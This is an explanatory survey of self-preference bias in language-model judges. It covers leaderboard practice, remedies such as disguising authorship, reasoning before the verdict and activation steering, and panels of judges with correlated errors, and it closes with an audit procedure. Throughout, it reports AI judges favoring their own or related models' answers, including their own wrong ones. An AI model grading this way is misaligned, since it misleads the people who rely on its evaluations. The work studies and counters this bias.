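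In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the strongest preference of any judge for its own provider's models, yet its ranking tied for the closest match to the human one. Human voters had placed Google's two models first and fourth, so favoring them could change little. The same preference could have reversed more pairs in a judge whose provider's models ranked in the middle of the list.

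A leaderboard's agreement with human votes can also weaken over time. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* found lower correlations than the benchmarks had reported at release, and AlpacaEval's was among those that fell most. To detect favoritism, a leaderboard would need to report the average change in rank for each model family, as in the Arena-Hard table above, and include enough models per family to rule out chance.

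### How leaderboards choose judges in 2026

According to *JudgeArena* (2026), most benchmarks of this kind still hard-code one closed model as the judge. A fixed judge is practical because scores from different judges aren't interchangeable, so a new judge would have to regrade all the old answers. *JudgeArena* offers software that runs MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with whichever judge the user selects and records each run's settings.

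Some leaderboards publish their judges' decisions, which outsiders can check for favoritism if they also have reference judgments for the same answers. LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, for example, includes the judgments behind Arena-Hard v2.0.

Human-vote leaderboards have begun to add automatic scores. In July 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, introduced AutoEval scores, which rate a new model while human votes are still coming in. Arena describes the scores as calibrated. If a model judge produces them, calibration against past votes could correct for the judge's general leniency, but it would not remove favoritism toward one model family unless it included a separate correction for each family.

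Arena has since studied the problem directly, in a September 2026 analysis that Han and Kim summarize. Twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from that year, and most favored their own answers and those of models from the same family. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the person who had voted on that comparison agreed only 60.6% of the time, though a single vote is a noisy standard.

Publishing a separate ranking for each judge would let readers see which positions depend on the choice of judge. The cost would be modest for a leaderboard the size of Arena-Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model at about $20 in 2024, so adding a second judge for 20 models would cost about $400.

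## Disguising authorship and changing how the judge works

Making an existing judge fairer could be cheaper than regrading old answers with a new one. Besides hiding model names, researchers have disguised the writing itself and changed how the judge reaches its verdict.

### Swapping two words

Mahbub and Feng tried a very small disguise on answers to their reading-comprehension questions. Each answer consists of an option and a short explanation, and exactly one answer in each pair was right. An outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked two words in the explanation in the judge's own answer and replaced them with synonyms, avoiding words that also appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed the same.

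The idea came from research on detecting machine-written text. Small edits tend to make a text much less predictable to the model that wrote it, but have less effect on its predictability to other models. If a judge relies on such cues to recognize its own writing, changing two words might be enough to disrupt that recognition.

After the swap, judges chose their own wrong answers less often. These are the results for four judges that the researchers added to their original five:

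| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer over its own wrong one | After the swap | Recognized its own answers overall | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The first three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved the most even though it hardly ever recognized its own answers to begin with, so reduced recognition can't explain much of its gain.

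The swap might also have worked by making the answers worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng had each judge compare pairs written by two other models, before and after the same kind of edit. Judges changed their preferences much less in these pairs than when the edited answer was their own. Thirty paid annotators also compared 500 original answers with their edited versions, with five annotators per pair, and found no difference in quality.

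Damaged quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't distinguish a judge that recognizes its own text from one that favors text it finds predictable. If an edit makes a text less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it, the second kind of judge would also react more strongly to edits of its own answers.

The swap affects right answers too. Across all comparisons with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

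The edit would produce this pattern if it made judges less likely to choose their own answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3's answer was right in 66% of its comparisons. If the edit lowered support for its answers by 5 points across the board, its overall accuracy would lose 3.3 points from the comparisons where its answer was right and gain 1.7 from those where it was wrong, a net loss of 1.6. A weak judge whose answers are wrong more often than right would gain accuracy. In the retest by Roytburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B didn't favor its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers on these questions, so its gain probably didn't come from removing self-preference.

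### Restyling code

Mahbub and Feng also disguised programs that Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had written for MBPP+ problems. Qwen3-Coder rewrote each program in a different coding style but kept the comments. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's on the test cases in the question.

When only the rival's program was right, Llama 3.1 chose it 25% of the time before the restyling and 30% after, averaged over six rivals. For Llama 3.3, the figure rose from 32% to 48%.

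Recognition again explains little of the improvement. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3's accuracy on these cases rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own programs stayed at about 14%. That comparison seems to include only 22 programs. The restyled code may also have been harder to read, even if its outputs matched those of the original code.

### When both answers sound like the judge

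If differences in style caused the whole bias, removing them all should eliminate it. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Contrary to their expectations, judges then identified their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

After the paraphrase, the answers differ mainly in which option each one supports. The judge can still prefer an answer because it repeats the judge's own mistake, and can identify the answer as its own for the same reason. Disguising authorship can't remove this difference, because the judge needs to see which option each answer supports to decide which is right.

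Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference cannot be completely eliminated, because the judge would have to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct. They suggest the more modest goal of keeping judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

Shared belief better explains why the bias survived than why it grew. A model might also make an argument less convincing when it paraphrases an answer it considers wrong. The human quality check doesn't rule this out, because it covered the synonym swaps and not the paraphrases.

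In another test, the researchers examined whether judges favored their own writing style or their own answers. They paired the judge's wrong answer with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's right answer with an explanation by the judge. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the right answer, while the two smaller ones became less likely to. The larger judges may have favored their own style or written stronger arguments for the right answer than the rival had.

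### One style or one training set for both models

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style and removed it from the reference panel for this test. With the attractive style, the DBG score (the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them) fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

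A change in answer quality could produce the same drop. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins, so its DBG score is 18.7 if the panel gives its answers a win rate of 31.3%, and 7.2 if the panel gives them 42.8%. DeepSeek-V3 could have caused this rise in the panel's win rate by improving the weaker model's answers as it rewrote them. Chen and colleagues checked that the meaning stayed similar by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, but correcting an error might hardly change an embedding.

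Rewriting also adds a model call for every answer. The judge then grades the rewrite instead of the candidate's own text, which is a serious drawback when clarity or tone is part of the task.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The models' DBG scores afterward were 2.1 and 1.1 points, each lower than both comparison figures the paper gives for that model. Those figures are 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another, under the same model names. The first pair probably belongs to the untrained base models and the second to the developers' own post-trained versions.

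This remedy changes the candidates as well as the judge, so benchmark designers can't apply it to models that other companies have already released. The two models may also prefer the style of their shared training data. That preference would cancel out when they judge each other, but it could still put a third model trained on different data at a disadvantage.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that has to reply with a single letter has no chance to check its work. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared this setup with two others. In one, the same model wrote a short chain of reasoning before its verdict. In the other, the judge was a version of the model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The table averages the harmful rate, the share of its own wrong answers that a judge prefers to right ones, over five judges:

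| Test set | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Average length of reasoning, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% | 157 and 981 tokens |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% | 170 and 479 tokens |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% | 281 and 1,348 tokens |

The first two columns compare the same models on the same answers. The long-reasoning judges are different models that wrote their own answers and made different mistakes, so longer reasoning alone may not explain the last drop.

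Reasoning could also lower the harmful rate without making the judge any less partial. A judge that works through the problem can discover that an answer is wrong whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this with their substitute-answer control, using short reasoning. The table shows how much more support judges gave their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, in percentage points, without and with reasoning:

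| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

In Roytburg and colleagues' figures, the excess fell with reasoning in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on MMLU. That is more favorable to reasoning than their description of the results. They call the results inconsistent and report increases for Qwen models and on MMLU, but the MMLU increases were only in the uncorrected rate, which rose for most judges. The clearest increases are for the two smaller Qwen models on math. Those judges may have repeated their original mistake while reasoning and then taken the matching answer as confirmation.

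However, the "before" and "after" figures cover different sets of cases, so the size of any single change is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, for example, the paper lists 29 wrong answers without reasoning and 148 with it.

Reasoning seems to help less when there is no problem for the judge to solve. Pombal and colleagues found no gain from more reasoning effort on IFEval, where the judge checks whether an answer followed instructions. Yang and colleagues found that asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly on open-ended questions.

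### Steering the judge's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change its activations while it judges. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it compared its own summaries of XSUM news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which summary was better.

As in the self-recognition experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery, the researchers added a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations. They made these vectors in two ways. The first takes the difference between two averages:

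vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

The second method starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the judge more likely to give the unbiased verdict and less likely to give the biased one. Barzdukas and colleagues tested the vectors with the authors hidden and with labels such as "your response". They compared the vectors with a written reminder about self-preference and with DPO training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

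The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original verdict. A perfect remedy would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the other two:

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
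| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Trained vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the undeserved votes. But a judge that always chose GPT-3.5 would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors came close to those scores. They mostly made the judge vote against its own summaries, good or bad. The trained vector with hidden authors reversed about half of the correct verdicts in both directions.

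Suppose a judge makes 100 comparisons, with 20 undeserved votes for itself, 40 deserved ones and 40 correct votes for its rival, so 80 of its verdicts are correct. The averaged vector with hidden authors would lower that to about 55 and the trained vector to 61, while DPO would raise it to 82. DPO corrected far fewer undeserved votes, but it's the only method in the table that would make this judge more accurate.

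The results for the reminder are strange. If the judge stopped voting for itself every time its answer deserved to win, it should also have stopped at least some of the times its answer didn't. These figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Steering could also bring the judge's average support for its own summaries close to the panel's. The averages can match even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because undeserved wins and losses cancel out. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that deserved and undeserved self-preference may not lie along a single direction in the activations. Their evidence comes mainly from one small judge and one summarization task. Also, nobody can steer a closed model through an ordinary API.

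### Five verdicts instead of one

A structured prompt also works with closed models. In the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, judges made separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then followed the majority.

Bias fell by an average of 31.5% across the four judges, all of which had strong self-preference. Much of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average drop for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) works out to only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

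Part of the drop could come from less consistent judging, because the bias score counts only verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. If LongCat gave 30% fewer such verdicts, its original rates of 74.1% for its own answers and 43.4% for the baseline would fall to 51.9% and 30.4%. The bias score would shrink by 30% without the judge becoming fairer. Yang and colleagues found that the judges could still identify clearly better answers, but that doesn't show how consistent they were on close pairs.

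The researchers had planned to treat every judge with a bias above 0.08 in either direction. Fourteen of their 20 models exceeded that limit, and results for the other ten would show whether the prompt also helps judges that underrate themselves. The prompt requires no retraining, but it raises the cost of each comparison.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | What it leaves in place |
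|---|---|---|
| Replacing two words with synonyms | 3 to 7 points more accurate on harmful cases for four judges; overall accuracy fell for three of nine (Mahbub and Feng) | Agreement with the judge's own mistakes |
| Restyling code | Better verdicts from two Llama judges, on few programs (Mahbub and Feng) | Misreadings of the problem that the judge repeats |
| Rewriting both answers in one style | Lower DBG scores, possibly because quality became more equal (Chen and colleagues) | Preferences about content |
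| Training both models on the same data | Lower DBG scores for two small models (Chen and colleagues) | Some self-preference, and any shared preference against outside models |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Fewer harmful votes on math, knowledge and code (Chen, Wei and colleagues); mixed results with a control (Roytburg and colleagues) | Mistakes that survive the reasoning, and most bias on open-ended tasks |
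| Steering activations | Up to 97% of undeserved self-votes reversed, along with 47% to 93% of deserved ones in those settings (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Difficulty telling good summaries from bad ones |
| Five separate choices and a majority vote | Average drop of 31.5% in four judges (Yang and colleagues) | Most of the bias in three of the four |

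## Judges from other families and panels of judges

All of these remedies keep the original judge. A benchmark designer can instead pick a judge unrelated to the candidates or combine the verdicts of several judges.

### Excluding relatives

The simplest rule is that a model may not judge its own outputs or those of other models in its family. In a pairwise comparison, the judge must come from a different family than both of the models being compared, because favoritism toward either one can distort the result.

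Using only judges from other families can exclude the best judge available. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was both the most accurate and the most biased of the twelve judges that Pombal and colleagues tested. Dropping GPT-5 entirely means losing its careful grading of other companies' programs, while dropping it only for OpenAI's candidates gives them a more lenient judge than the other candidates have.

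The rule also misses undisclosed relations, such as when a candidate was trained on the judge's answers. It would also let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 judge each other, even though Koyama and colleagues found that each favors the other.

A third cost is that candidates with different judges are no longer directly comparable. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, had models try to work out the main idea of a research paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Three judges scored each model's guess from 1 to 10, and the average was its score. All three judges were also candidates. The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the average of the other two:

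| Judge | Candidates from its own family | Other candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +1.51 | +1.21 | +0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.13 | −0.46 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.71 | −0.88 | +0.17 |

If the benchmark dropped the judge from each candidate's own family and averaged the other two, Gemma's score would fall by 1.51/3 = 0.50 points and Qwen's would rise by 0.71/3 = 0.24, so the gap between them would shift by 0.74. Favoritism accounts for only 0.04 points of that shift. The rest is because Gemma would lose the most generous judge and Qwen the strictest, while other candidates would keep both.

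To correct for this, a designer can estimate each judge's leniency on candidates unrelated to any of the judges (here Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and subtract it from that judge's scores before averaging. This works if a judge is about equally lenient with every candidate.

The correction was less necessary for one of Gao and colleagues' main results, which measures how much each candidate's score rose when a list of possible approaches included the paper's idea instead of a decoy. This compares each candidate with itself, so a judge's general leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out. Leaving out related judges changed these gains by at most 0.08 points and did not change their order.

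### What one relative adds to a panel

A panel can include judges from a candidate's own family and still limit the influence of each. If the panel averages its judges' scores, the effect of one related judge's favoritism is divided by the number of judges. With the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues measured, one related judge on a panel of five adds 6.7/5 ≈ 1.3 points to the candidate's average, which is still more than the median gap of 1.09 points in AlpacaEval's top ten.

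If every candidate has exactly one relative on the panel, equal lifts cancel because all the candidates get the same bonus. Unequal lifts don't. The four judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues form a panel of this kind, and their published averages show both cases:

| Family | Lift from its own judge | Average from all four judges | Average without its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.6 points | 56.3% | 54.4% |
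| Yi | 7.6 | 44.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama | 3.4 | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 8.4 | 48.0% | 45.9% |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, so the gap between them is 12.3 points either way. Gemma's lift is five points larger than Llama's. On a panel of four, this difference narrows Llama's lead by about 1.25 points.

Candidates from families without a judge on the panel get no same-family bonus. With a 6.7-point lift, even a panel with one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give those companies' models 2.2 points that a Mistral model would not get. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses a panel of this kind and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other two. It found only a small self-preference, nearly all of it from the Google judge, so the bonuses were unequal.

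Under majority voting, the vote of a judge from the candidate's model family affects the result only when the other judges are evenly split. Suppose five judges vote independently on two equally good answers. The other four split 2–2 in 37.5% of cases, so if favoritism makes one judge 6.7 percentage points more likely to pick the candidate, the candidate's win rate rises by 2.5 points. That is almost twice the effect of averaging the five judges' results. If each judge would otherwise pick the candidate 80% of the time, the increase under majority voting falls to 1.0 point.

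Real judges agree more often than independent ones would, so a judge from the same family as the model being evaluated has fewer chances to decide a panel's verdict. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether AI reviewers had caught them. The three judges agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, so one judge's vote could have determined at most 6.5% of the panel's verdicts. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone then reviewed the doubtful cases. Several of the AI reviewers were also Claude models, so this step gave a judge from their own family the final say, although it reversed only 2.7% of the decisions.

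A panel can also use the median to limit the effect of one extreme score. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that under standard polling a single faulty judge can bias the result without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine scores. On a fixed scale the effect is limited; if five judges score from 1 to 10, one judge can move the average by at most 1.8 points. Robust methods work best against extreme scores, so they offer less protection against a small bonus that a judge gives its own family, and none against a preference that most of the panel shares.

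Awuni and colleagues also measured how often pairwise results depend on who is on the panel. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, the panel's outcome differed from that of their balanced four-judge panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Gemma judging alone differed from the balanced panel in 58.3%, mostly because it tends to choose whichever answer comes first. The 18.5% includes changes from any cause. A few points of favoritism spread over a panel would probably change far fewer outcomes, so much of the figure may be ordinary disagreement between judges.

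### Panels compared with single judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* argued for panels in 2024. It combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of models on Arena-Hard was also closer to the human ranking, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo.

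Most of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 on Natural Questions did not come from combining judges. Each of the three small models beat GPT-4 there on its own, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The panel's kappa was only 0.014 higher than that of Haiku, its best member on those questions, and slightly lower than Haiku's on another set.

The evidence on favoritism is stronger. The panel's errors, measured against human grades, varied less across candidates than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, a candidate was overrated most when it judged its own answers.

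A newer panel also showed little gain in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) combined Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS judges. The panel agreed with the human majority on 85.9% of items, compared with 82.3% to 84.8% for its individual members. The difference was well within the margin of error.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a panel reduces self-preference in rubric grading. They took a majority vote of five judges from five companies and recalculated the over-passing ratio, where 1 means that a model's own failures get no special treatment:

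| Model | IFEval, judging itself | IFEval, panel | LiveCodeBench, judging itself | LiveCodeBench, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell significantly on LiveCodeBench for every model except Qwen, but none of the changes on IFEval was significant on its own. Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels reduce the bias but don't remove it.

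The ratio of 4.18 that remains for GPT-5 is not all due to favoritism. For the panel to pass one of GPT-5's failed tests, at least two judges from other companies have to pass it. GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than those of weaker models, so even an impartial panel would miss more of them. This difference probably also explains why the panel's ratios for Gemma and Llama are far below 1.

Pombal and colleagues also report that including accurate judges reduces the bias more than including many families, but their regression doesn't show this, so the question remains open. The regression covers 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average self-preference of the members when each judges alone, not the self-preference of their combined vote. It also finds that more accurate members have higher self-preference ratios, the opposite of what the claim implies. This is to be expected,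 since GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and the most biased.

Koyama and colleagues built a weighted panel of models to judge image captions, choosing the members and weights to match human ratings of other captions. Their preferred version has five members, including GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. On the standardized scale described earlier, InternVL2.5 favored its own captions by 3.03, while the panel favored them by 0.34. For GPT-4o, the figures were 1.08 and 0.23.

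The panel overcorrected for one member, LLaVA-OneVision, which favored its own captions by 1.83, while the panel marked them down by 0.90. The panel's agreement with people was about the same as GPT-4o's on one set of captions and 2.5 points lower on another. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because Koyama and colleagues chose this version for having the lowest bias of the six they tried. The two larger versions were more biased.

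### Why nine judges can count as two

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that their five judges agreed more often than chance even on tests that every candidate had failed. The correct verdict on those tests is always "fail", so the extra agreement means the judges overlooked the same failures.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. The calculation starts from n judges whose errors all have variance σ² and a correlation of r with one another. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

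effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges. On 1,000 items from MNLI, each judge decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference judgment was the most common choice of 100 people. Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and calculated the correlation between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

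On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is about 2.3 here.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if its members had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently:

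| Test set | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a designer needs the correct answers to identify that judge. Even a unanimous panel was wrong on 9.1% of MNLI items.

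Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and models that all define "contradiction" more strictly than the crowd does will be marked wrong on the same items. This can't explain the whole result, because the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench doesn't use crowd votes as its standard.

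Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

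The reliable vote-weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* models these correlations more fully, so it does not treat votes from judges that usually agree as independent evidence. Weighting cannot recover the right answer when every judge makes the same mistake.

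Kohli's figures measure accuracy, and a panel can still dilute favoritism even when its members' errors are correlated. Each judge's error on a candidate has a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that judge. If one of five judges comes from the candidate's family, averaging the five scores cuts that judge's specific part to a fifth and leaves the shared part unchanged. A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable protection against one company's judge favoring that company's models, but not against a preference for long answers that all the judges share.

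### A procedure for evaluators

Awuni and colleagues suggest a short audit for panels that compare answers in pairs. Together with the other studies, it points to six steps:

1. List the known relations between judges and candidates. DeShong and colleagues provide a useful model, a table with one column for judges related to the student model and another for judges related to the source of its training data. Where a developer hasn't disclosed the training data, write "unknown" instead of "no".

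2. Balance the panel. Give every candidate the same number of relatives, preferably none. If that isn't possible, leave out the related judges for each candidate and correct for the leniency of those that remain.

3. Show each pair in both orders, and report how often the verdict reverses. If a judge has a stable preference and expresses it correctly with probability p each time, it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% in the study by Awuni and colleagues is therefore a sign of position bias, not just random error.

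4. Publish the results for each judge as well as the combined result. Gao and colleagues do this, and their tables show that GPT-5.4 came first with every judge. Gemma-4-31B came second even when GPT-OSS-120B was the only judge, so the Gemma judge's favoritism can't explain that position.

5. Check a sample against people or automatic tests, and break the results down by model family. Include cases on which the judges disagreed, since Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference on IFEval after removing them, but also some unanimous ones, which can be wrong too. A win rate based on 100 human verdicts has a margin of error of about 10 points, and one based on 400 has a margin of about 5. Samples of this size can expose a poor judge but not a 1.3-point bonus.

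6. Rerun the ranking without each family of judges in turn, and compare the changes with those from an unchanged rerun. Removing one family from the balanced panel of Awuni and colleagues changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. If two candidates swap places when one company's judges are removed, report them as tied.
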